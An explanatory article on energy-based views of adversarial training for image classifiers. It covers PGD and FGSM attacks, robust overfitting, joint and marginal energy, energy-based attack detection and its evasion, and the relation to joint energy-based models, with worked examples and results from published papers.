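# Energy-based views of adversarial training and what they reveal about robust generalisation

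## What are adversarial training, robust generalisation and the energy of an input?

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not alter its answers. At each training step, an algorithm changes the examples to make the classifier fail, and the classifier then learns from the changed examples. The resulting robustness only partly carries over to new data. An adversarially trained image classifier typically withstands many more attacks on its training images than on new ones, and long training often widens the gap. Researchers call robustness on new data robust generalisation, and they have not settled on an explanation for the gap.

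Some of them approach the problem through energy, a number that a model assigns to each input. Energy is low for inputs the model treats as likely and high for those it treats as unlikely. Researchers can compute it from the outputs of any ordinary classifier, and then track the difference in energy between a clean image and its attacked version during training.

### Classifiers, attacks and the threat model

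A neural-network classifier with K classes takes an input x, such as an image, and computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. Write f(x,k) for the logit of class k on input x. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp f(x,y) / Σₖ exp f(x,k)

The sum runs over all K classes. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

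Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to lower a loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, L(x,y) = −log p(y|x), where y is the true class. This loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the true class a probability near one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong because an attacker has added a perturbation δ, often one too small for a person to notice. The threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, usually those with norm at most a budget ε. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this budget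 lets the attacker change each value by at most eight levels.

The attacker wants the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. Computing it exactly is infeasible for most deep networks, so attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. When δ is small, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of δ and this gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the dot product is largest when every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes this single step.

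A straight-line approximation becomes less accurate over longer distances. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π returns any pixel value that has left the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 in most of its CIFAR-10 experiments. Ten such steps in one direction would move a pixel value 20/255 from its start, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

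The strength of PGD depends on its settings, so it is poorly suited to comparing defences from different laboratories. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that AutoAttack is widely used because it is repeatable and has no parameters to tune.

### The min-max objective

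Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem. It looks for the parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x,y), of max L(x+δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of examples, holds the attacked inputs fixed, and takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce the loss on them. It is not obvious that this lowers the objective, because changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, justified the step with Danskin's theorem from optimisation. For a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at a maximiser of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the outer one. PGD finds only an approximate maximiser, so the theorem does not strictly cover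 this procedure, but the adversarial loss fell consistently in Madry and colleagues' experiments.

Standard adversarial training is this procedure with PGD and the cross-entropy loss. TRADES, a widely used variant, minimises the cross-entropy on the clean input plus a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on the clean and the attacked input. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the attack in TRADES maximises it. A larger β gives more priority to consistency under attack relative to accuracy on clean inputs.

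### Robust error and the robust generalisation gap

Training minimises the loss in order to lower the rate of mistakes under attack. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, define adversarial risk as the probability that, for a random example (x,y), some input within ε of x leads the classifier to an answer other than y. Robust error is the share of inputs in a data set for which this happens. An input counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation succeeds, so the classifier must also label the clean input (δ = 0) correctly. When ε = 0, robust error equals the ordinary error rate.

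Neither training nor testing handles robust error directly. A count of mistakes has no useful gradient, so training uses the cross-entropy instead. In testing, published figures for "robust error" nearly always mean the error rate under a named attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack. This rate is a lower bound on the true robust error, because another attack may succeed where the named one fails. Figures from PGD and AutoAttack are therefore not interchangeable. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no allowed change to a given input alters the prediction.

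The robust generalisation gap is the robust error on new data minus the robust error on the training data, both measured with the same attack. A gap near zero doesn't by itself show that a classifier is robust, because a classifier that misclassifies every attacked input in both sets also has a gap of zero. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the robust error on new data.

That error remains high. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. The 98 models listed for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 correctly classify, on average, 87.49% of clean test images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. Part of the difficulty may be the amount of data needed. *Does Order Matter* (2026), in its survey of earlier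 work, reports that robust learning can need significantly more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple data models.

The gap also changes during training, and Rice and colleagues published the curve that made this widely known. They repeated standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, a common image architecture. The learning rate, which scales each parameter update, started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten after epochs 100 and 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Shortly after the first reduction, the robust error on test images under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while the robust loss on the training data kept falling, a pattern called robust overfitting.

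In the same run, error on clean test images went from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have seen a slight improvement. The same paper reports robust overfitting on three other data sets, shown here for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Data set | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Clean error at lowest | Clean error at end |
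|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

ImageNet is the exception on clean error, which rose by 13.5 points. The ImageNet figures come from further training a published model, and they fluctuated much more from epoch to epoch than the others.

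The lowest error in such a table slightly understates the method's true error, because the best checkpoint was chosen by its test error. When Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network and used 1,000 held-back training images to decide when to stop, they obtained a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint. Stopping early also changed the ranking of methods. Against the 20-step PGD attack from the original TRADES evaluation, standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% robust error, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES on the same architecture. The TRADES figure also depended on an early checkpoint, and without early stopping its error ended at 50.6%.

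Later work has reproduced the pattern. In the main CIFAR-10 run of *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robustness on test data peaked at epoch 108 of 200. In the paper's comparison of different budgets, the model with a budget of 8/255 fell from 47.8% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint to 42.5% at its last. Overfitting was much milder at 2/255. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu and colleagues, 2020) tracked the gap between training and test robustness under other learning-rate schedules. Training again had an early stage with a gap of at most 10 percentage points and a late stage with a larger one, although the schedule affected when the late stage began.

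Robust overfitting is distinct from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs in training with one-step attacks such as FGSM. In catastrophic overfitting, the classifier adapts to the weak attack, and its robustness to PGD falls to near zero within a few epochs. A stronger attack on the training data exposes this failure. Robust overfitting does not show up on the training data, where robustness keeps improving while robustness to the same attack falls on the test data.

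### A classifier as an energy-based model

The idea of energy comes from statistical physics, where a system is more likely to occupy a state of low energy than one of high energy. Machine learning uses the same relation, the Boltzmann form, to define a probability density over inputs:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The energy function E assigns a single number to each input and can be almost any function that a network can compute. The constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and it makes the density integrate to one. For images, that integral runs over every possible picture. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes Z as often unknown and intractable to compute. Comparing two inputs does not require Z, because it cancels in the ratio p(x*)/p(x), which equals exp(E(x) − E(x*)).

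Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, observed that the logits of any classifier already define such a model. They took the joint energy of an input and a class to be minus the logit:

E(x,y) = −f(x,y), which gives p(x,y) = exp f(x,y) / Z

Summing this joint density over the classes gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = Σₖ exp f(x,k) / Z. Comparison with the Boltzmann form then yields the marginal energy:

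E(x) = −log Σₖ exp f(x,k)

The densities p(x,y) and p(x) have the same Z, because normalising either one involves summing the same terms over classes and integrating over inputs. Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax formula for p(y|x), so the classifier's predictions are unchanged. The new interpretation only adds a density over inputs.

The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large, so E(x) is below minus the largest logit by at most log K, or about 2.3 for ten classes. The marginal energy is therefore approximately minus the logit of the class that the classifier favours, whether or not that is the true class. The joint energy E(x,y) is minus the logit of the true class.

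Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula connects the two energies to the loss:

L(x,y) = −log p(y|x) = −f(x,y) + log Σₖ exp f(x,k) = E(x,y) − E(x)

The cross-entropy is the joint energy minus the marginal energy. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) base their analysis of adversarial training on this identity in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*. The difference cannot be negative, because the sum inside E(x) includes the term for the true class, and it approaches zero as that term dominates the sum. An attack can increase the cross-entropy by raising the joint energy, lowering the marginal energy, or both, and attacks differ in how they combine the two.

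A low marginal energy means only that the model assigns the input a high density. Cross-entropy training does not fit p(x) to the distribution of real images, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to add a separate training term to do that. When Mirza and colleagues describe attacked inputs as more likely than natural ones, they specify that they mean likely under the model.

### A worked example and the sign of the energy gap

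Suppose a three-class classifier gives the logits (4, 1, 0) for a clean input whose true class is 1. The joint energy is −4. The exponentials of the logits are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 58.32, and the logarithm of the sum is 4.066. The marginal energy is therefore −4.066 and the loss is −4 + 4.066 = 0.066. Now suppose an attack changes the logits to (2, 5, 0), so the classifier picks class 2. The exponentials sum to 156.80, and the same steps give the second column of figures below.

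| Quantity | Clean input x | Attacked input x* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 1, 0) | (2, 5, 0) | |
| Probability of the true class | 0.936 | 0.047 | −0.889 |
| Joint energy | −4 | −2 | +2 |
| Marginal energy | −4.066 | −5.055 | −0.989 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | 3.055 | +2.989 |

The attack raises the joint energy by 2, because the logit of the true class falls from 4 to 2. It lowers the marginal energy by 0.989, because the largest logit rises from 4 to 5. Both changes increase the loss. Although the classifier now mislabels the attacked input, the model assigns it about 2.7 times the density of the clean one.

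The energy gap is the marginal energy of the clean input minus that of the attacked input, E(x) − E(x*). This is the order that Mirza and colleagues use. The gap is positive when the attack lowers the marginal energy, and in the example it is +0.989. For the joint energy the natural order is the reverse. Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, count a rise in E(x,y) under attack as a positive change. With these two conventions, the loss identity gives a simple rule:

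rise in loss = rise in joint energy + energy gap

In the example this is 2.989 = 2 + 0.989.

The class probabilities alone do not determine the energy gap. Subtracting 3 from each of the attacked logits gives (−1, 2, −3) and leaves every class probability unchanged, along with the loss of 3.055. The marginal energy of the attacked input, however, is now −2.055, and the energy gap is −2.011 instead of +0.989. The joint energy has risen by 5 instead of 2, which offsets the change in the gap and keeps the loss the same. A constant added to the logits of every input would cancel out of the gap, but a shift that varies between inputs does not. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier leaves this freedom to shift the logits unused, while the energy interpretation uses it to define a density over inputs. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every prediction and have the same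 robust error while their energy gaps differ in size and even in sign.

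## Do attacks raise or lower an input's energy?

Two papers on the energy of attacked inputs appear to contradict each other because they use different definitions of energy. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as high-energy inputs close to real data. They measured the joint energy E(x,y), which is minus the logit of the true class. In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) found that attacked images have much lower energy than clean ones. They measured the marginal energy E(x), which depends on all the logits.

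An input can have a high joint energy and a low marginal energy because the joint density p(x,y) equals p(y|x) p(x). An attack that makes the true class y very improbable can lower p(x,y) while raising p(x). In the earlier three-class example, the attack multiplied the model's p(x) by about 2.7 and divided its p(x,y) by about 7.4.

The ambiguity persists in newer work. Jiang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) that perturbations almost surely move images out of high-density regions into low-density, high-energy ones. They support this with plots of joint energy. A high joint energy means that the model gives a low density to the image paired with its true label, but the image itself can still have a high density.

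### The gradient that PGD follows

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, so it climbs the cross-entropy of the true class. That loss is the joint energy minus the marginal energy, and its gradient with respect to the input splits in the same way:

∇L(x,y) = ∇E(x,y) − ∇E(x)

Mirza and colleagues use this split to explain both findings: PGD pushes the input towards higher joint energy and lower marginal energy. They also point out that −∇E(x) equals ∇ log p(x), because Z does not depend on x. This gradient is the score, which some image generators follow to produce likely samples. PGD therefore partly moves the input towards higher density under the model.

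The split gives two ways to raise the loss, raising the joint energy E(x,y) and lowering the marginal energy E(x), and these can conflict. If a = ∇E(x,y) and b = ∇E(x), a small step along a − b changes the joint energy in proportion to a·(a − b) and the marginal energy in proportion to b·(a − b). The first product minus the second is ‖a − b‖², which is never negative, so the loss does not fall, but the marginal energy may rise or fall. On a confidently classified input, the true class dominates the sum inside E(x), so a and b are nearly equal, and a step that lowers the true logit usually raises both energies.

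A classifier with two classes and logits (t, −t) makes this concrete. Suppose the true class comes first and an attack steadily reduces t.

| Logits | Prediction | Joint energy | Marginal energy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −4) | Correct | −4 | −4.000 | 0.000 |
| (1, −1) | Correct | −1 | −1.127 | 0.127 |
| (0, 0) | Tie | 0 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| (−1, 1) | Wrong | 1 | −1.127 | 2.127 |
| (−4, 4) | Wrong | 4 | −4.000 | 8.000 |
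| (−10, 10) | Wrong | 10 | −10.000 | 20.000 |

The joint energy rises throughout the attack. The marginal energy rises until the input reaches the decision boundary, then falls. It drops below its starting value only when the classifier has become more confident in the wrong class than it was in the right one. PGD can easily push an input that far, because it keeps increasing the loss after the input is misclassified. The cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the sign function keeps every step the same size however small the gradient is.

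A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, j. It minimises the cross-entropy of that class, E(x,j) − E(x), so its steps follow −∇E(x,j) + ∇E(x), with both signs reversed from the untargeted case. The first term lowers the joint energy of the target class, and the second raises the marginal energy, which Mirza and colleagues describe as movement against the score. But once class j dominates, E(x) is almost equal to E(x,j), so lowering one lowers the other. The algebra again doesn't determine whether the marginal energy rises or falls overall, so this has to be measured for each attack.

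### Energy shifts under different attacks

In 2024 Mirza and colleagues compared attacks on a single non-robust classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench that correctly labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. They plotted the distributions of both energies before and after each attack. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the step size 2/255, with 20 steps for most of the gradient-based attacks. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), Mirza, Briglia and colleagues repeated the comparison on non-robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with the same budget, and added FGSM and an attack that uses a diffusion model. The table combines the two sets of results.

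| Attack | How it works | Effect on marginal energy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Many steps up the cross-entropy | Falls sharply |
| APGD | PGD with an automatic step size | Falls |
| PGD-KL | PGD on the divergence used in TRADES | Falls |
| Diff-PGD | PGD-like images from a diffusion model | Falls |
| FGSM | One step up the cross-entropy | Rises |
| APGD-T | Targeted version of APGD | Rises |
| FAB | Search for a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary | Rises |
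| APGD-DLR | Steps that shrink a ratio of logit differences | Almost unchanged, or a slight rise |
| Carlini–Wagner | Search for a small perturbation that closes the gap between two logits | Almost unchanged, or a slight rise |
| Square | Random search without gradients | Almost unchanged |

Multi-step attacks on the cross-entropy lower the marginal energy, as Beadini and Masi found, and raise the joint energy, as Zhu and colleagues found. Under PGD, the clean and attacked distributions of marginal energy hardly overlap. The margin-based attacks, APGD-DLR and Carlini–Wagner, shift the marginal energy only slightly. Mirza and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the attacks' objectives, which only require a wrong logit to exceed the true one and contain no term that lowers the marginal energy. The Carlini–Wagner result is less comparable with the rest because the 2024 experiments used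 an ℓ2 constraint for that attack instead of the ℓ∞ budget.

FGSM is harder to explain because it increases the same loss as PGD but moves the marginal energy in the opposite direction. The 2025 paper suggests that a single step approximates the maximisation too coarsely. The two-class example suggests, more specifically, that a single step may leave many images close to the decision boundary, where the marginal energy is high, while further steps move them well past it.

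Experiments that vary the number of PGD steps fit this picture. Beadini and Masi attacked an ordinary classifier on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with up to 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. The average marginal energy fell as the number of steps grew. Accuracy dropped from 84% to 8% at the smallest number of steps they plotted and was 0% at all the larger ones, so the later steps caused few or no further errors but continued to lower the energy. Mirza and colleagues saw the same trend with up to 50 steps on the WideResNet and on residual networks of 20, 32 and 56 layers. The size of the drop also depended on the architecture and the data set. On CIFAR-10 the deeper networks showed much smaller drops, while on CIFAR-100 the differences between depths largely disappeared and the energies of all three networks ended near −50.

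An attack can lower an image's marginal energy without fooling the classifier. PGD-KL lowered the average marginal energy of the WideResNet much as ordinary PGD did, yet the classifier still labelled about 35% of the images correctly, compared with almost none under PGD. The joint energies formed two clusters, one where the true logit had fallen and the attack had worked, and another where the true logit had risen and the classifier had become more confident in the right answer. The second outcome can happen because PGD-KL maximises the KL divergence, which grows whenever the prediction changes, even if a fairly confident correct prediction becomes an extremely confident one. The largest logit rose in both clusters, so the marginal energy fell in both.

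### Attacks that keep the marginal energy high

Beadini and Masi built a detector based on the low marginal energy of PGD images. It flags an input as attacked when E(x) is at or below a threshold, which they chose on validation data. On CIFAR-10 it caught 98.38% of the PGD images and wrongly flagged 1.62% of the clean ones. On Imagenette the figures were 98.24% and 1.37%. It caught only 85.45% of the CIFAR-10 images attacked with APGD, which they had not used to set the threshold.

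They then defeated their own detector. Their High-Energy PGD maximises the loss plus a multiple λ of the marginal energy:

L(x,y) + λE(x) = E(x,y) − (1 − λ)E(x)

With λ = 0 this is ordinary PGD. With λ = 1 the marginal energy term disappears and the attack raises only the joint energy. Beadini and Masi used λ = 1.2, which rewards an increase in both energies. The energies of the attacked images then largely overlapped those of clean images and hardly changed with the number of steps. Accuracy on Imagenette still fell from 84% to 14%, then to 1% and then to zero, only slightly more slowly than under ordinary PGD.

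Zhu and colleagues had already tested the case λ = 1. They attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, once by raising the full loss and once by raising the joint energy alone.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.39% | 78.54% |
| Raise the cross-entropy | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Raise the joint energy only | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The two attacks were equally effective. Low marginal energy is therefore a by-product of one way of attacking a classifier, and an attacker who knows that a defender monitors marginal energy can avoid lowering it with little loss of effectiveness.

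### Adding one function to every logit

The measurements above concern particular trained networks. Whether they reveal anything about classification itself is a separate matter, because the class probabilities do not determine the energy gap, as the shifted logits in the earlier example showed. To see how much freedom this leaves, add the same function g(x) to all the logits f(x,k). The function may vary from input to input but not from class to class. The energies become:

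- new joint energy = E(x,y) − g(x)
- new marginal energy = E(x) − g(x)
- new energy gap = E(x) − E(x*) + g(x*) − g(x)

The loss and its gradient stay the same, so PGD finds the same perturbations. But the energy gap can take any value, because g can differ by any amount between x and x*.

Setting g(x) = E(x) turns the logits into the log-probabilities log p(k|x), which many programs compute anyway. The marginal energy is then zero for every input, clean or attacked, so the energy gap vanishes and Beadini and Masi's detector would have no difference to detect. More generally, for any function h(x), setting g(x) = E(x) − h(x) produces a classifier with the same predictions and marginal energy h(x), so the predictions do not determine the marginal energy.

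The joint energy has the same weakness, since g(x) shifts it too. But g(x) does not change the differences between logits, or the loss, which depends only on those differences. When an attack raises the loss, the increase is the sum of the rise in joint energy and the energy gap, and how it divides between them depends on g. So neither "attacks raise the joint energy" nor "attacks lower the marginal energy" follows from the predictions alone.

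In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications*, Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) describe the same freedom in the softmax and conclude that standard training does not optimise p(x) at all. Zhu and colleagues measured how each parameter update in adversarial training changed the energies of attacked images, and their results are consistent with this conclusion. The updates lowered the joint energy, but the change in marginal energy fluctuated around zero.

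### What "more likely" means

An energy defines a probability density only if Z is finite. For a classifier, Z is the integral of Σₖ exp f(x,k) over all inputs, and classification training does not ensure that this integral converges when inputs are unbounded. For example, if the input is a single number x and the two logits are x and −x, the integrand eˣ + e⁻ˣ grows without limit in both directions, so Z is infinite and no density exists. Adding g(x) = −x² to both logits leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the integral converge to about 4.55. Whether a classifier defines a density can therefore depend on g, which its predictions do not determine.

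Images avoid the worst of this problem because pixel values have a fixed range, so continuous logits are bounded and Z is finite. The density can still be meaningless as a description of images. For example, if the logits are log-probabilities, every possible picture, including pure noise, has the same density.

The energy gap does not involve Z, so it is well defined for any classifier. If the model defines a density, a gap of 3 means that the attacked image has about 20 times the density of the clean one. Otherwise, the gap only compares two sums of exponentials.

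High density under the model also differs from high density under the data. As Mirza and colleagues note, norm-bounded attacks produce images outside the distribution of real ones, even when the model gives those images a higher density. This is unsurprising because PGD climbs a function that contains log p(x), so it tends to find inputs where the model's density is high, whether or not real images occur there.

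A model fitted to real images can still give higher density to images from a different data set. Grathwohl and colleagues measured how often models trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image a higher density than an image from another data set. Random guessing would score 50%. Glow, a generative model whose density can be computed exactly, scored only 5% against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Grathwohl and colleagues also draw on a distinction between density and mass. A point may have a very high density yet lie in such a small region that the model would almost never generate it.

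### Why trained networks have regular energies

Energies in trained networks are not arbitrary, although the argument from g(x) proves that they could be. PGD lowered the marginal energy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Imagenette and ImageNet, and on networks of several depths. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a simple threshold separated PGD images from clean ones with few mistakes. An arbitrary g would not produce such consistent results.

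Related evidence comes from the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives the example of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 that receives one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image. Its highest softmax probabilities for the two are almost the same, 1.0 and 0.99, but their marginal energies are much easier to tell apart. This bears directly on g(x), because the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals −log Σₖ exp(f(x,k) − m), where m is the largest logit. That expression is the marginal energy with g(x) = −m, a choice that removes the overall level of the logits. In the paper's experiments, energy detected unfamiliar images better than softmax confidence did, so the component of the energy that predictions ignore can carry information in a trained network.

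Unfamiliar images tend to have higher marginal energy than familiar ones, whereas PGD images have lower, as Beadini and Masi note. A rule that treats high energy as the sign of an abnormal input would therefore classify PGD images as exceptionally normal.

The last layer partly explains this regularity. In most classifiers it is linear, with f(x,k) = wₖ·h(x) + bₖ, where h(x) is the vector of features from the earlier layers. A loss that depends only on the class probabilities does not change when the same amount is added to every logit, so its derivatives with respect to the K logits sum to zero. Gradient descent on such a loss therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors wₖ. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls that sum towards zero, so the average logit tends to stay small.

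If the average logit is exactly zero, the freedom has gone and the predictions do determine the marginal energy:

E(x) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x)

The marginal energy is then the average log-probability over the classes. It is very low when the classifier gives all but one class extremely small probabilities, as happens after many steps of PGD. The two-class example follows this formula exactly because its logits sum to zero. By this explanation, the low energy of PGD images mostly reflects extreme confidence in the wrong class. The explanation may not hold for networks with a different last layer, or for those trained with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately and so does not preserve the sum of the weight vectors. It also explains only why the energies are regular, and gives no reason to regard a low-energy image as realistic.

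### Fixing g(x) by generative training

A stronger remedy is to train the density as well as the predictions. Grathwohl and colleagues did this with their joint energy-based model, or JEM, which maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary classification and ignores g(x). The second term depends on it, because it lowers the marginal energy of real images relative to that of images sampled from the model. In the ideal case, as Dai and Du show for maximum-likelihood training with sufficiently rich models, the energy equals −log of the data density plus a constant. The constant cancels from the energy gap, which then has a definite meaning:

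E(x) − E(x*) = log [ p_data(x*) / p_data(x) ]

For such a model, a positive gap would mean that the attacked image really is more likely than the clean one under the data distribution. If attacked images lie outside the distribution of real images, the gap should be negative, whereas PGD produces a positive gap in ordinary classifiers.

Existing models fall well short of this ideal. Training them requires samples from the model's own density, and practical samplers stop after a limited number of steps, which biases the estimates. Sustek and colleagues report that training often diverges and that, before their changes, restarting from an earlier checkpoint seemed to be the only dependable fix. They suspect one cause is that a density, unlike a class probability, can become arbitrarily large at a point. In Grathwohl and colleagues' comparison, JEM did better than chance but was far from reliable,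 giving CIFAR-10 images the higher density 67% of the time against SVHN and 75% against CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

Generative training also has not removed the large energy differences that attacks cause. Jiang and colleagues found that the average difference in energy between clean CIFAR-10 images and their attacked versions was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier and 5.93 for JEM. JEM's differences varied more from image to image, and it classified only 7.28% of the images correctly under PGD.

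## Is adversarial training a form of energy-based learning?

Adversarial training and energy-based learning both alternate between moving some inputs along a gradient and updating the network's parameters to correct the energies of the resulting inputs. Several papers argue that adversarial training is therefore a form of energy-based learning, and they use this to explain why robust classifiers can generate recognisable images without being trained to. The two procedures share part of an update rule, but they differ in where they search for inputs and in what they do with the inputs they find.

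### Maximum likelihood with Langevin sampling

Maximum-likelihood training chooses the parameters θ that make the training data as probable as possible. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, the gradient with respect to the parameters has two terms:

∇θ log p(x) = −∇θE(x) + average of ∇θE(x′) over samples x′ from the model

A step along this gradient lowers the energy of the real input x and raises the energy of inputs that are likely under the model, which researchers call negative samples. The term that raises energy comes from Z. Without it, training could lower the energy of every input by the same amount, which would leave the density unchanged. The two terms balance when the model's density matches that of the data.

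Langevin dynamics supplies the negative samples. It starts from noise and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α∇E(xₜ) + √(2α) · ξₜ

where ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient moves the point towards low energy, and the noise stops it from settling in the nearest minimum. After enough small steps, the points follow the model's density.

Practical samplers depart from this procedure. To train their joint energy-based model, JEM, Grathwohl and colleagues took 20 sampling steps per update, starting 5% of the samples from uniform noise and the rest from stored samples. Their step size was 1 and their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas the formula requires 1.41. With so little noise, the sampler is nearly plain gradient descent on the energy. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) reports that image quality often dropped as the number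 of steps increased.

This kind of training is also fragile. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, repeated the original JEM experiment and matched its accuracy (92.88% against 92.90%), but all four runs then collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, including two with a modified sampler. In the two runs that logged the collapse, the average energy of the negative samples jumped from about −0.3 to more than 37 within an epoch, and test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%. This instability is one reason researchers have looked to adversarial training for a substitute.

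### Adversarial training in the same terms

Standard adversarial training lowers the loss E(x\*,y) − E(x\*) at an attacked input x\*. The gradient of the marginal energy is an average of the joint energies' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so the update direction is

−∇θL(x\*,y) = −∇θE(x\*,y) + Σₖ p(k|x\*) ∇θE(x\*,k)

This has the same form as the maximum-likelihood gradient, which lowers one energy and raises the average energy over the model's own predictions. But the image is x\* in both terms, so the update contrasts a correct label with incorrect ones and never contrasts a real image with an unreal one.

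| | Maximum likelihood with Langevin sampling | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the search | Noise or a stored sample | A training image |
| Direction | Down the marginal energy | Up the loss, E(x,y) − E(x) |
| Limit on distance | Only the range of pixel values | At most ε from the image |
| Update at the input found | Raises its marginal energy | Lowers the joint energy of its true class, with an opposing push on its marginal energy |
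| Update at the clean image | Lowers its marginal energy | None |

Zhu and colleagues argue that energy-based training and adversarial training both make the energy low and smooth around real images, which lets a sampler that moves toward lower energy arrive at something realistic. Energy-based training does this by finding low-energy inputs away from the data and raising their energy, while adversarial training finds inputs with high joint energy next to the data and lowers that energy.

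They illustrate the claim by plotting the joint energy around one CIFAR-10 image along two random directions. The surface is sharp for an ordinary classifier and smoother and lower for an adversarially trained one, although the lowest region still lies to one side of the image. One image and two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are weak evidence about the whole surface.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the attack with random noise. They trained ordinary classifiers on images with Gaussian noise at strengths of 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255, and generated pictures from each. Objects were hard to recognise at the weakest setting, but cars, birds and ships were recognisable at the strongest. Clean accuracy was almost the same for all three classifiers. They interpret adding noise as a random search for nearby high-energy images, which needs larger perturbations than an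 attack does because it rarely finds the worst direction. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that any training which makes the logits change slowly around the data gives smoother gradients for generating images.

Adversarial training perturbs images only within a small distance, so it does not directly constrain the energy in the regions where a generator starts from noise. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and an image of uniform noise lies at a root-mean-square ℓ2 distance of at least 16 from any given image. A common ℓ2 budget for adversarial training is 0.5. Training with Langevin sampling, by contrast, visits these distant regions and corrects their energies. Low, smooth energy near the data can explain why a generator stays there, but not how it gets there from noise.

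### JEAT

Image generation with a robust classifier usually works like a targeted attack without a tight limit on the perturbation size. It starts from a random image and uses gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy for a chosen class, E(x,y) − E(x). As in any targeted attack, the second term pushes towards images to which the model assigns lower probability. Zhu and colleagues got better images by dropping that term and minimising only the joint energy, E(x,y).

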